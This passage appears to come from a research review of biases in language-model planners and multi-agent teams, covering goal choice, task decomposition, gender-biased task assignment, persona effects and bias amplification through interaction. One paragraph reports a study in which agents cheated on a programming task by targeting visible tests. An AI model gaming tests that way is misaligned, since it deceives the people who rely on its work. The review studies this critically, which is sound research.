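The researchers compared 175 people with five models, which played 50 times each. Four were general models from 2025, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments. Every prompt included the history of the game so far.

They used entropy to measure how widely a player spread its choices. Entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the share of free turns the player spent on potion i. It is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 if the player picks all six equally often.

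| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Same potion as on the previous turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Two-ingredient potion chosen | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| List position of favourite potion (0 = first) | 2.11 | 1.66 | 2.42 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.16 |
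| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipes in the test, familiar potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct recipes in the test, new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept brewing it. It was right 87% of the time when it could choose freely but only 22% of the time in the test, not much more than a player would score by knowing only one of the six recipes. People were right 40% of the time when choosing freely and 64% of the time in the test, because they had tried to learn all the recipes even though nobody paid them to.

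Claude's favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs, and it usually stayed with that potion even though it almost never found the recipe. The researchers had shuffled the potions between versions of the game, so a potion's position was unrelated to its merits. Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, so an audit that compared only this average would have missed the position bias. The bias may also explain the average, because four of the six potions in the version of the game that the paper prints have two ingredients, and a player who always takes the first item would choose one of them about two-thirds of the time.

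Gemini came closest to people and learned nearly every recipe, but its runs varied much less than people did. On the test of familiar potions, the standard deviation was 3 percentage points for Gemini and 32 for people.

Changing the prompt had mixed effects. When told to reason step by step before each choice, Qwen lost its preference for potions late in the list, and its entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73. GPT-5's entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.04 under the same prompt because it became even better at repeating one success. Asking models to behave like a student taking part for course credit left GPT-5 and Qwen about as narrow as before, but Gemini cycled through all the potions in a fixed order about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

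In another version, acrobatic moves replaced the potions. Claude succeeded 45% of the time during free choice, up from 7%, but concentrated on a single goal just as heavily, and Gemini's entropy dropped from 1.51 to 1.02. With invented words, Claude's success rate was only 17%. Wording can evidently affect a model's success at a goal without changing how it chooses one.

The researchers also had the newer GPT-5.4 play on a web page like the one people had used. Its entropy was 0.30, and it tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked.

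A second game tested whether players give up a goal when a better one appears. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time, and they lost their catch so far if they switched to another kind. People stuck with a goal for longer than was optimal. GPT-5 stuck with one even longer, while Claude switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. The order of the options changed on every turn, so position bias can't explain this persistence. A planner with the same habit might keep a repair crew on a job long after a more urgent one had come up.

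### One planner for many agents

When many people set goals separately, their preferences partly cancel out, but copies of one model may share a preference. Suppose ten repair crews each have their own planner, and each planner has a 20% chance of leaving out zone B. If the planners err independently, the chance that all ten leave it out is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they are copies of one model that react identically to the same prompt, the chance is 20%.

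Partial similarity has a smaller effect of the same kind. If the errors of n planners each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding planners shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves ρσ². It doesn't reduce a bias that all the planners share, such as Claude's choice of the first item.

GPT-5's favourites were in different places in the list from run to run. Ten separate GPT-5 planners might therefore pick different potions, although some of this spread comes from the shuffling. A single GPT-5 planner setting goals for ten agents would lack even that variety. If it also supplied their training goals, the agents would get little practice at goals other than its favourites.

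These inferences come from a laboratory game with one player and nothing at stake. The prompt asked which potion the player would like to create and didn't mention that learning all of them mattered, so repeating a success was reasonable. A working planner usually has a task that rules out most goals. People are also not always the right standard, as Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge, because an operator may want a planner that sticks to what works. Gemini and GPT-5 differ so much that the results describe particular models better than language models in general. The position bias is the most worrying result for planners, since no operator would want the order of a list to decide which district gets a repair crew.

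### Dividing a goal into parts

Research on decomposition has mostly tested whether models do it correctly. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a model splits a mission, such as opening a green door and then picking up a red ball, into subgoals. A scripted bot carries these out and fills in small steps, but it never receives the mission, so it fails if the model omits an essential part. *LAGO* (2026) describes typical faults in how a language model divides work among software agents. Subtasks may be too broad or too narrow, or they may overlap, so that agents make conflicting edits. The plan may also lack a step for checking the result.

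There appears to be no study of whether models divide goals with a consistent bias that the task doesn't justify. For instance, a planner might always include a final safety check for one district and leave it out for another. Each plan could pass a correctness test even if the pattern across plans was unfair.

A small audit by Hounwanou and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement. They had Qwen-2.5 14B divide 20 grid-world tasks into subgoals and compared the results with decompositions written by hand. The model's plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the reference, and they covered only 54.8% of the reference subgoals. The model may tend to split tasks too finely. However, a subgoal counted as a match only if it contained at least half of the reference subgoal's main words, so a correct subgoal in different words would count as both superfluous and missing.

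### When the model knows what a measurement is for

Some subgoals require an agent to find something out, such as how many jobs are waiting in zone B. The answer should not depend on how the team plans to use it. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested whether this holds for a language model's measurements. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. They added one sentence to half of the prompts, disclosing that the score would help predict the company's stock returns for that month.

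The researchers then calculated how much the fifth of companies with the highest scores out-earned the fifth with the lowest. For months before the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023, the gap was 1.552% a month with the extra sentence and 1.069% without it. For months after the cutoff, the gaps were nearly the same, at 2.269% and 2.239%.

If the extra sentence had made the model read more carefully, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. Cao and colleagues conclude that the stated purpose shifted the scores towards patterns in returns that the model had learned in training. Results were similar for scores of competitive pressure, which they used to predict earnings. A later version of the study adds that prompt instructions can't fully remove the effect, and that an unintentional hint earlier in the conversation can cause it.

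For planners, the study has implications only for subgoals that measure or check something. A language model told to inspect a road so that a convoy can leave on time may lean towards reporting that the road is clear, and withholding the reason would be an easy precaution. The study does not imply that planners should choose subgoals without knowing the final goal, because a subgoal is meant to serve that goal. It also did not involve agents or plans. The advantage depended on the model having learned about the period in question, and a planner facing new events lacks such knowledge.

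### Keeping the decomposition that works best

Instead of trusting a model's first answer, developers can try several. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, have a language model propose several decompositions of a task, train an agent on each, and keep the one with the highest average return, meaning total reward per episode. In symbols, they choose

d* = argmax J(d), for d in D,

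where D is the set of proposed decompositions and J(d) is the average return of an agent trained on d.

In DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, the best division had three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door, and reach the goal. It did better than a version with two extra subgoals for walking to the key and to the door, and better than the single instruction to go to the goal. *LAGO* also found that dividing a goal more finely isn't always better.

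Selection of this kind removes a bias if the bias lowers the return and the model has also proposed something better. Plans with pointless steps would probably lose, as the five-part plan did. But all the candidates come from the same model, so if none of them includes a certain step, as with Codex and the wooden pickaxe, comparing them will not add it.

Choosing plans by return also leaves ties to chance. If two robots are equally able, always sending the first into the dusty room earns as much as alternating between them. Chance also affects the choice when returns do differ, because the highest of several noisy averages is partly due to luck. Comparing plans reliably therefore requires repeated training, which multiplies the computation needed.

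Selection can even favour a bias if the bias earns more reward. In the example of the two repair zones, always choosing zone A earned the most when the reward was the number of completed jobs, so selection would keep a plan that gave zone B no service.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison tested their method only in grid worlds with one agent, and name coordination among several agents as future work. A planner for a team also has to decide which agent gets each subgoal, a choice that doesn't arise with a single agent.

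## Do language models hand out tasks unfairly?

When a task leaves open which agent gets which subgoal, as in Overcooked's Cramped Room, the planner's tendencies can determine the assignment. Researchers have studied this mostly by having language models assign work to people, or to software agents playing people, because names and pronouns are easy to vary.

### Who fixes the computers?

*Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2024) tested three models on 111 short scenarios written by GPT-4. The scenarios are set in families, offices, hospitals, politics, law, schools and teams in general. Each has three or four characters and the same number of tasks. The number of stereotypically male and female tasks matches the number of men and women, so a scenario with two men and two women has two tasks of each kind. The only information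 given about the characters is their names and genders.

In one scenario, Rachel, Lily, Alex and James run a school computer lab. Somebody has to repair faults, somebody has to provide technical support, and these count as the male tasks. The female tasks are keeping the sign-in sheet and organising the schedule. If Alex and James get both technical jobs, the assignment is stereotypical and scores 1. If James then swaps with Lily, each pair of tasks is shared between a man and a woman, and the assignment is neutral and scores 0. If Rachel and Lily get both technical jobs, it is anti-stereotypical and scores −1. The bias score is the average over all assignments:

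score = (b_s − b_a) / a

Here b_s is the number of stereotypical assignments, b_a is the number of anti-stereotypical ones, and a is the total. Six stereotypical, three neutral and one anti-stereotypical assignment would give (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5.

Borah and Mihalcea first had a single model assign the tasks. In a second version, a separate copy of the model played each character. Each copy proposed an assignment without seeing the others' proposals, discussed the proposals with the other copies for two rounds, and then gave a final answer. The scores are averages over five runs.

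| Model | Single model | Team, before discussion | Team, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Handing out tasks at random, one per person, does not always give an average score of 0. With two men and two women, a sixth of the assignments are stereotypical, a sixth are anti-stereotypical and the rest are neutral, so the average is 0. With two women and one man, the man gets the one male task a third of the time, which counts as stereotypical. Otherwise he and one of the women get the female tasks, which counts as neutral. An anti-stereotypical result is impossible, so the average is 0.33. The single models still scored well above that, making stereotypical assignments in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with 17% to 33% by chance.

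Discussion raised all three scores, although Mistral's hardly changed. But the GPT-4 team finished at 0.55, below the 0.70 that GPT-4 scored by itself, so these results don't show that a team is more biased than a single planner. Discussion had a larger effect when each agent had private instructions to claim the same task for itself. Those instructions lowered the first scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral to 0.27 and 0.25, and discussion brought both back to 0.57.

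A smaller test used a computer science project with two female and two male students. When asked to choose a leader, GPT-4 agents picked a man every time, and agents based on the other two models did so 60% of the time. When asked who was to blame for a missed deadline, the agents named a man in 70% to 80% of cases. They often assumed that men had taken on the most important and time-consuming work, the same stereotype that led them to choose men as leaders.

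### Training and reflection as remedies

Borah and Mihalcea tried two ways of reducing the bias, fine-tuning and self-reflection. For fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, they used 222 descriptions of task assignments, each with a short explanation of why the assignment was or wasn't biased, and held back a fifth of them for checking. In self-reflection, each agent received a definition of implicit bias, criticised its own first assignment and revised it before the discussion. Some versions of the prompt also included worked examples.

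Fine-tuning and self-reflection were both tested on 32 new scenarios from areas that the training examples did not cover, such as film and broadcasting. Fine-tuning reduced bias more, and its effect was visible in the agents' first assignments. The two together worked best. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agents that also reflected with the help of examples had a bias score of 0.01. The best Mistral score was 0.16, or 0.06 when the agents had private goals. GPT-4 could not be fine-tuned at the time. Self-reflection pushed its score below zero, which means it favoured anti-stereotypical assignments.

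The fine-tuning result is encouraging because the models had learned to recognise biased assignments rather than to make fair ones, and the improvement carried over to new settings. But recognition alone isn't enough, as Resnik argued. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly judged whether an assignment was biased 83% of the time, more often than the other two models, yet it had the highest bias score when it assigned tasks by itself.

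The self-reflection result is weaker evidence because the prompt nearly specifies the answer. It instructs the agents to give the stereotypically male roles to one man and one woman, and to do the same with the female roles. Following that instruction is better evidence of obedience than of fairness. The target is also odd for teams of three. In one test scenario, Lisa, Jack and Ana have to recalibrate a camera, decorate a guest lounge and proofread scripts. The outcome counts as neutral only if Jack doesn't get the camera. A planner that scored 0 on every such team would never give the only man the technical job, which is also a rule based on gender.

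Balancing assignments by group could also make a planner send the wrong robot, because real agents differ in what they can do. Borah and Mihalcea's characters have no skills, so balancing the genders doesn't give any task to a less capable character.

### Real profiles

In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) used candidates with some evidence of skill. They collected 1,000 programmer profiles from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sorted them into 100 groups of ten, with two people each from the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat each chose six people from every group and gave each of them one of 56 software tasks. Each model repeated this ten times per group, for a total of 3,000 team decisions.

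The researchers then estimated how pronouns and country affected selection when the rest of the profile, such as experience and technologies mentioned, stayed the same. They report odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of selection, meaning the chance of being selected divided by the chance of not being selected. Since six of ten candidates get a place, typical odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Compared with "he/him" candidates, "they/them" candidates had an odds ratio of about 0.04 with GPT-4o-mini and Claude and 0.18 with DeepSeek. These ratios would lower a 60% chance of selection to about 6% with the first two models and 21% with DeepSeek. For "she/her" candidates, the odds ratio was 0.79 with GPT-4o-mini, which would lower a 60% chance to 54%, and the other models showed no clear difference.

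The results for country don't follow a simple pattern of prejudice. The paper's introduction lists Nigerians among the candidates who were less likely to be chosen, but in its results their odds of being chosen were 1.39 to 1.54 times those of Americans in all three models.

The task results are also less stereotypical than the paper's discussion suggests. Parziale and colleagues write that the models disproportionately gave women clerical and supportive work. But their estimates compare each kind of task with coding, and by that measure DeepSeek and Claude gave women clerical tasks much less often than men. All three models also gave women fewer tasks that involve working out a project's requirements, although an earlier study by Treude and colleagues, which Parziale and colleagues cite, had found that a model associated this work with women. Pronouns evidently affected which tasks people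 were given, but the direction of the effect may depend on the model and the wording of the task.

The results are less certain than they look. Every profile appears in ten runs, and the analysis seems to count these as independent observations, which would exaggerate the precision. Some groups are also tiny. Claude's odds ratio for people who use "any/all" pronouns is 72,306, with no upper limit on the error, so there must have been too few of them to support an estimate. The researchers also didn't change the pronouns on a given profile, so differences between profiles that their list of features missed could explain part of the result. They do describe a study by Nakano and colleagues in which changing only a candidate's location could change whether ChatGPT recruited that person.

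### When two teams fit equally well

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, avoided that problem by moving names between otherwise identical students. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 divided classes of 28 students among four software teams: interface design, core development, databases and quality assurance. Each of the 140 names suggested a gender and one of seven nationalities, and nothing else about the students did. Each model made 11,200 assignments, with the students in a new random order for each run.

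When the models had only the students' names, a man's odds of being assigned to core development instead of interface design were about 8 times a woman's with GPT-4.1, 20 times with DeepSeek and more than 100 times with GPT-5.2. Since the names gave no relevant information, a cautious planner might have assigned the students at random.

The researchers then gave each student a set of skills that suited two of the teams. The models chose one of those two teams in 99.2% of cases, but gender still affected which one. Among students whose skills suited both core development and interface design, men's odds of going to core development were 2.5 times women's with GPT-4.1, 2.8 times with GPT-5.2 and 1.4 times with DeepSeek. An odds ratio of 2.8 means that if half of the women with these skills went to core development, 74% of the equally skilled men would.

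Gender had no significant effect in any of the models when the tie was between databases and quality assurance. The effects of nationality were inconsistent once the models were given the students' skills. Some of these effects may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The gender gap between core development and interface design is more credible because it appeared in all three models.

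This is the best evidence so far about what a planner might do, because it separates decisions settled by the task from those left open. Good information about skills corrected most of the bias, but the bias remained where skills left a tie. As Entezami and colleagues point out, each student's placement looks reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only across many placements.

The models Borah and Mihalcea tested are several generations old, and even the newest in these studies, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, are behind the strongest models in use in late 2026, which may behave differently. But more capable models haven't reliably assigned tasks more fairly. GPT-4 was the most capable of the three models that Borah and Mihalcea tested, and it had the highest bias score without discussion. GPT-5.2 showed a larger gender gap than the older GPT-4.1, both with and without information about skills.

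### When the label changes the worker

A label can also affect how well an agent does its work. Developers often begin an agent's instructions with an identity, or persona, such as a profession. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) assigned 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The agents then did tasks unrelated to their personas: playing a card game, doing simulated household chores, shopping online, operating a computer and querying databases.

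The largest drop was 26.2 percentage points, in the card game, where DeepSeek scored 71.2% without a persona and 45.0% when told that it was from Africa. Qwen3 fell from 61.7% to 37.9% as a white person, and GPT-4o-mini from 78.2% to 59.1% as somebody from America. Scores on the other tasks changed much less, with those for operating a computer and querying databases mostly staying within 2 to 5 points of the original. Some personas raised scores, such as DeepSeek's on the household chores, which rose from 86% to 92% as a Black person.

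These figures don't isolate the effect of identity. The agents without a persona started directly with the task, while the others first had a short exchange in which they accepted a role. That exchange might lower the score whatever the role, and all six racial and geographic personas did lower GPT-4o-mini's score in the card game. Comparing personas with each other avoids this problem. DeepSeek's scores then range from 45.0% as a person from Africa to 77.0% as a white person, a bigger difference than the one in the headline.

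The household results call for more caution. As a man, GPT-4o-mini reached 88% of its original score of 52%, which Cao, Sun and Yue interpret as a sign of stereotypes about housework. But every household score they print for race and origin is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 test tasks, so the difference would be about three tasks.

Even so, a label that changes performance could make a biased allocation look justified. Suppose a planner is choosing between two copies of DeepSeek-V3 for jobs like the card game. One copy is told it is white and the other that it is from Africa, and the planner prefers the first because of a stereotype. If the copies perform as they did in the experiment, the first will win 77% of its games and the second 45%. An auditor who compares the allocation with these results will conclude that the planner chose the better worker, even though the copies are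 the same model and both would win about 71% without the labels.

A system that learns from results would reach the same conclusion and strengthen the preference. Unlike the repair crew's advantage in zone A, this difference exists before either agent has practised anything. Swapping the two labels would reveal the cause, because the better results would move with the label.

This example is an inference, because the experiment involved single agents and nobody allocated work to them. The example also assumes that a persona changes performance in the direction the planner expects from its stereotype. That may be wrong, since Qwen3 did worst in the card game with the persona that helped DeepSeek.

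### Robots have no gender

A planner that knows a warehouse robot only by its position and battery level can't treat it according to ethnicity. The findings about gender and nationality still apply directly when the planner also assigns jobs to people, or when it assigns machines to serve people and knows who those people are. In the second case, it might send a more capable robot to one household and a slower one to another based on who lives there. None of the studies so far tested this kind of allocation, so the likelihood of such bias has to be inferred from how models treat people as workers.

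Developers sometimes give agents human names, which can also bias how tasks are assigned. A planner might treat two identical robots differently if they are called "Rachel" and "James", as it does with students' names. This is plausible because Borah and Mihalcea's characters were themselves software agents with only a name and a gender. It is unclear whether the effect persists when the planner is told that the named agent is a machine, such as a forklift. Numbering the robots instead would be a simple precaution.

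Titles are harder to remove because they can carry useful information. *Belief in Authority (2026)* notes that many systems give their agents roles such as chief technology officer, programmer or supervisor, and report that this improves performance, but that research has mostly overlooked how the authority in these titles might bias the agents. In the persona experiment, job titles alone affected performance. GPT-4o-mini did worst at household chores when called a labourer, and DeepSeek improved when called a doctor. The experiment didn't test whether a planner would also give the "doctor" more of the demanding work.

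A planner may also favour familiar brands when it chooses among agents built on different companies' models. The closest evidence comes from work by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Entezami and colleagues, which found that language models systematically favour certain providers when they write code that depends on outside services. But a brand, unlike a robot's name, can be a fair clue to quality, so a preference for one is a bias only if it goes beyond the difference in performance.

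List order can affect even agents with no names or titles, because a planner has to receive them in some order. Borah and Mihalcea varied the order of the genders, and Entezami and colleagues shuffled the students. This kept effects of position from being mistaken for effects of gender, but neither study measured the effect of position itself. The clearest evidence that it might matter is Claude's preference for the first item in the potion game, though Claude was choosing between goals there, so extending the result to agents is an inference. If it does extend to them, the first robot on a fixed list would get more of the work, or more of one kind of work, for no good reason.

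Agents can become typecast even when nothing distinguishes them at the start. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace where all the agents used the same model and instructions and had only numbers for names. Jobs ranged from data scientist to janitor, and every agent had an 80% chance of success at each job. In one version, a program assigned the jobs at random. In another, a language model acted as the boss and assigned them after reading the record of past work and conversations. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

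Afterwards the agents described which jobs suited each of their colleagues. Guo and Xu measured typecasting with an index:

RSI = (C_max / C_total) × ln N

N is the number of job categories, C_total is the total score over all categories and C_max is the score of the highest one. With the study's four categories, an even spread gives 0.35 and complete concentration in one category gives 1.39. The average was about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 with the boss, which means the leading category's share of the total score rose from about half to about 65%.

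Neither figure should be compared directly with 0.35, because a few lucky successes can put one category ahead. The difference between the two figures is more informative, though part of it may not come from bias. If the boss keeps giving an agent the same job, its colleagues will have seen it do little else and will associate it with that job. Still, the boss had no good reason to specialise the agents, since their chances of success never changed.

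Across all runs, the models associated the numbered agents with the various jobs about equally often. They still typecast agents within each run, but chance determined which one became the data scientist. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with descriptions of age, gender and appearance, systematic associations between people and jobs returned. Typecasting could matter more with agents that learn than it did in this simulation. A robot that happened to do well in its first few cleaning jobs might get most of the later ones, and its policy would then get little training on anything else.

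## Does interaction among agents enlarge the bias?

In Borah and Mihalcea's scenarios, discussion made task assignments slightly more stereotyped. Whether interaction generally does this depends partly on whether the agents make the same mistakes. They can correct one another if their mistakes differ, but agents that share a model or defer to the group may repeat the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation.

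Suppose three planners vote on which of two goals to pursue, and each picks the wrong one 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them err together is:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If three planners are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If their errors always coincide, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, so the second and third planners don't reduce the error rate. Copies of one model may come close to the second case, since Gemini's runs in the potion game varied much less than people did.

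Voting can also enlarge a bias when the planners are independent. If three planners each pick zone A in 60% of rounds, like the one in the two-zone example, the majority picks A in 64.8% of rounds. With nine planners, it picks A in 73.3%. Voting increases the share of whichever option each planner already picks more often, which helps if that option is correct but not if the work should be split evenly.

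### Nine models, about two votes

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

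Kohli converts the correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Some of these sentence pairs also divided people, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Better planners may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less able to catch each other's.

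Discussion differs from voting because agents can change their answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from one round of debate to the next. Its experiments fit this prediction, and most of the benefit of using several agents came from the majority vote. If so, discussion alone should neither enlarge nor reduce a bias. But the result depends on assumptions about how agents respond to one another, which may not hold when agents have social identities or instructions to win.

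### Roles and rules of discussion

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' identities, the underlying model and the rules of discussion. Pairs of agents answered questions from three tests of stereotyping and could revise their answers over up to four turns. A question might ask whether an older or a younger colleague resists change, without giving evidence about either. The correct answer is always "unknown", and the other two options are stereotypes.

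In one version, the agents had no social identity, and in another they represented the groups in the question, such as old and young people. They were told to cooperate, to debate critically or to compete by stressing that their own answers were better. The table shows the percentage of final answers without a stereotype on BBQ, one of the tests.

| | GPT-4.1-mini, no identity | GPT-4.1-mini, groups in question | Llama 3.1 8B, groups in question |
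|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 91.3 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| Cooperating pair | 91.5 | 70.6 | 36.4 |
| Debating pair | 90.6 | 59.4 | 37.5 |
| Competing pair | 85.8 | 11.5 | 17.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that teams generally resist stereotypes less well than single agents. Most of their comparisons support this, but cooperating GPT-4.1-mini agents without identities did at least as well as a single agent on all three tests. On StereoSet, one of the three, 82.8% of the team's answers were free of stereotypes, compared with 76.9% of the single agent's.

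Most of the bias also arose before the agents interacted. Among Nguyen and colleagues' GPT-4.1-mini agents that represented the groups in question, over 86% of biases appeared in the first answers, and the number of biased agents then fell slightly. The pairs may have started out biased partly because each member represented only one group, while the single agent represented both. Comparing a single agent with a pair therefore changes the agents' viewpoint as well as their number. The competing agents are better evidence that interaction does harm, because they began with less bias than the others but ended with far more.

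An effect of instructions can look like an effect of teamwork. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents cheated on a programming task when they worked alone, and 33% cheated in the first round of teamwork. But the teams' shared record was still empty in that round, so no agent had yet seen a teammate cheat. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

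### When agents have to choose

Li, Gao and Wang (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Nguyen and colleagues. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, they gave agents 70 scenarios, such as a decision about an organ transplant, and had them divide 100% of the priority among three people who differed in age, gender and ethnicity. Each agent also gave a reason, which later agents read before making their own division.

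Li, Gao and Wang used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the divisions were. It is zero when all three people get the same share, and it rises from 0.267 to 0.400 when a division of 60%, 20% and 20% becomes 70%, 20% and 10%. In a densely connected team of GPT-4o-mini agents, the coefficient ended at 2.04 times its value for the first agent. The ratio was 1.20 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 with a mixture of both models. Assigning professions or roles such as "analyst" didn't stop the increase either.

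The difference in design may explain the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues' agents could answer "unknown" if they noticed a stereotype. The agents in the priority test had to divide the shares among three people, and their prompt told them to consider age, race and gender. Using the Gini coefficient to measure bias also counts every unequal division as biased, even though age can be medically relevant to a transplant. The increase therefore shows that agents became more decisive as they read one another's reasons, but only part of it may be unfair. Still, like the agents in the priority test, a planner that has to send its only repair crew somewhere can't answer "unknown".

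Debates between different models have less predictable effects. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams of three models to predict people's incomes or whether they would repay a loan. One of their measures of bias was the difference in accuracy between men and women. The median team's difference was smaller than a single member's, by about 3% for income and 8% for loans. But one team had a difference of at least 13.3 percentage points, although none of its members exceeded 11.5, and on some measures bias rose up to tenfold. The income test covered only 488 people, so small changes may be noise, and large multiples can result when a member's own bias is close to zero.

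### Biases that appear only in groups

A group can develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

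Calling a language model for every move in a large group would cost too much, so Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. They used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to tens of thousands of agents. They tested four models and 11 word pairs, with all agents in a group based on the same model.

Interaction sometimes amplified a preference the agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one among agents that started out neutral. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Single Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama agents had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

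Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents were initially neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs. That figure rose to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can make either word win in a small group, but in a large group they mostly cancel out, and a slight tendency in how agents react to their memories determines the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

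An earlier study by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, explains how such a tendency can arise. In one of its games, agents chose between M and Q and had no clear initial preference. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. A bias toward M appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had chosen M and then Q, while its partners chose the opposite each time, next chose M with probability 0.848. With the letters swapped, the agent next chose Q with probability only 0.451. An unbiased agent would have the same probability in both cases.

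This kind of bias is new in that testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal it. But the rules of the game favour neither letter, so the uneven reaction probably comes from the model's training, though the wording of the prompt may contribute. The bias may therefore be inherited but visible only when agents have a history. The typecasting that Guo and Xu observed among numbered agents was different, because chance determined which agent got which role.

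Both words in the naming game are equally good solutions, and Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcome is desirable, so the game does not show that large groups produce unfair goals. Their agents also all used one model and could interact with anyone in the group, whereas a working team of agents may have a fixed structure and use several models.

### Whose opinion counts

A group's decision can also depend on who makes an argument. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gave agents a gender or ethnicity and had them discuss 455 science questions and 854 debatable claims. The researchers used language models to write the opening answers and arguments in advance, so they could change an agent's identity without changing its words. They measured trust by how often an agent without an identity adopted the other agent's position, and insistence by how often an agent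 with an identity kept its own.

Averaged over the three models and both tasks, the gap between the most and least trusted identities was 6.7 percentage points, and the corresponding gap in insistence was 4.7 points. When GPT-4o agents argued about claims, they persuaded the other agent 66.4% of the time when playing white people and 77.5% of the time when playing Black people. Differences in competence can't easily explain such gaps, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the science questions without discussion varied by only 2.2 points between gender identities, while trust varied by 10.8 points.

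Li, Liu and Feng conclude that agents representing men and white people are less trusted and less insistent. The trust pattern is common but has exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V3 agents trusting those representing men most on the science questions. The insistence pattern is weaker. When GPT-4o and Gemini agents argued about claims, those representing women were the least insistent of the five gender identities.

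The tasks differ, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the preference for male leaders that Borah and Mihalcea found. Choosing a leader from names alone encourages models to rely on job stereotypes, while judging an argument may bring out different associations. Safety training might also make models less likely to reject arguments from disadvantaged groups, although the experiment didn't test this.

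Agents also tended to agree with their own group. In debates about claims, Gemini agents adopted the position of an agent with the same ethnicity 46.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% across all pairs of ethnicities. More participants could widen differences between groups. With Gemini, the gap between how often Black agents persuaded white agents and how often white agents persuaded Black agents grew from 10 to 27 points as the number of persuaders increased.

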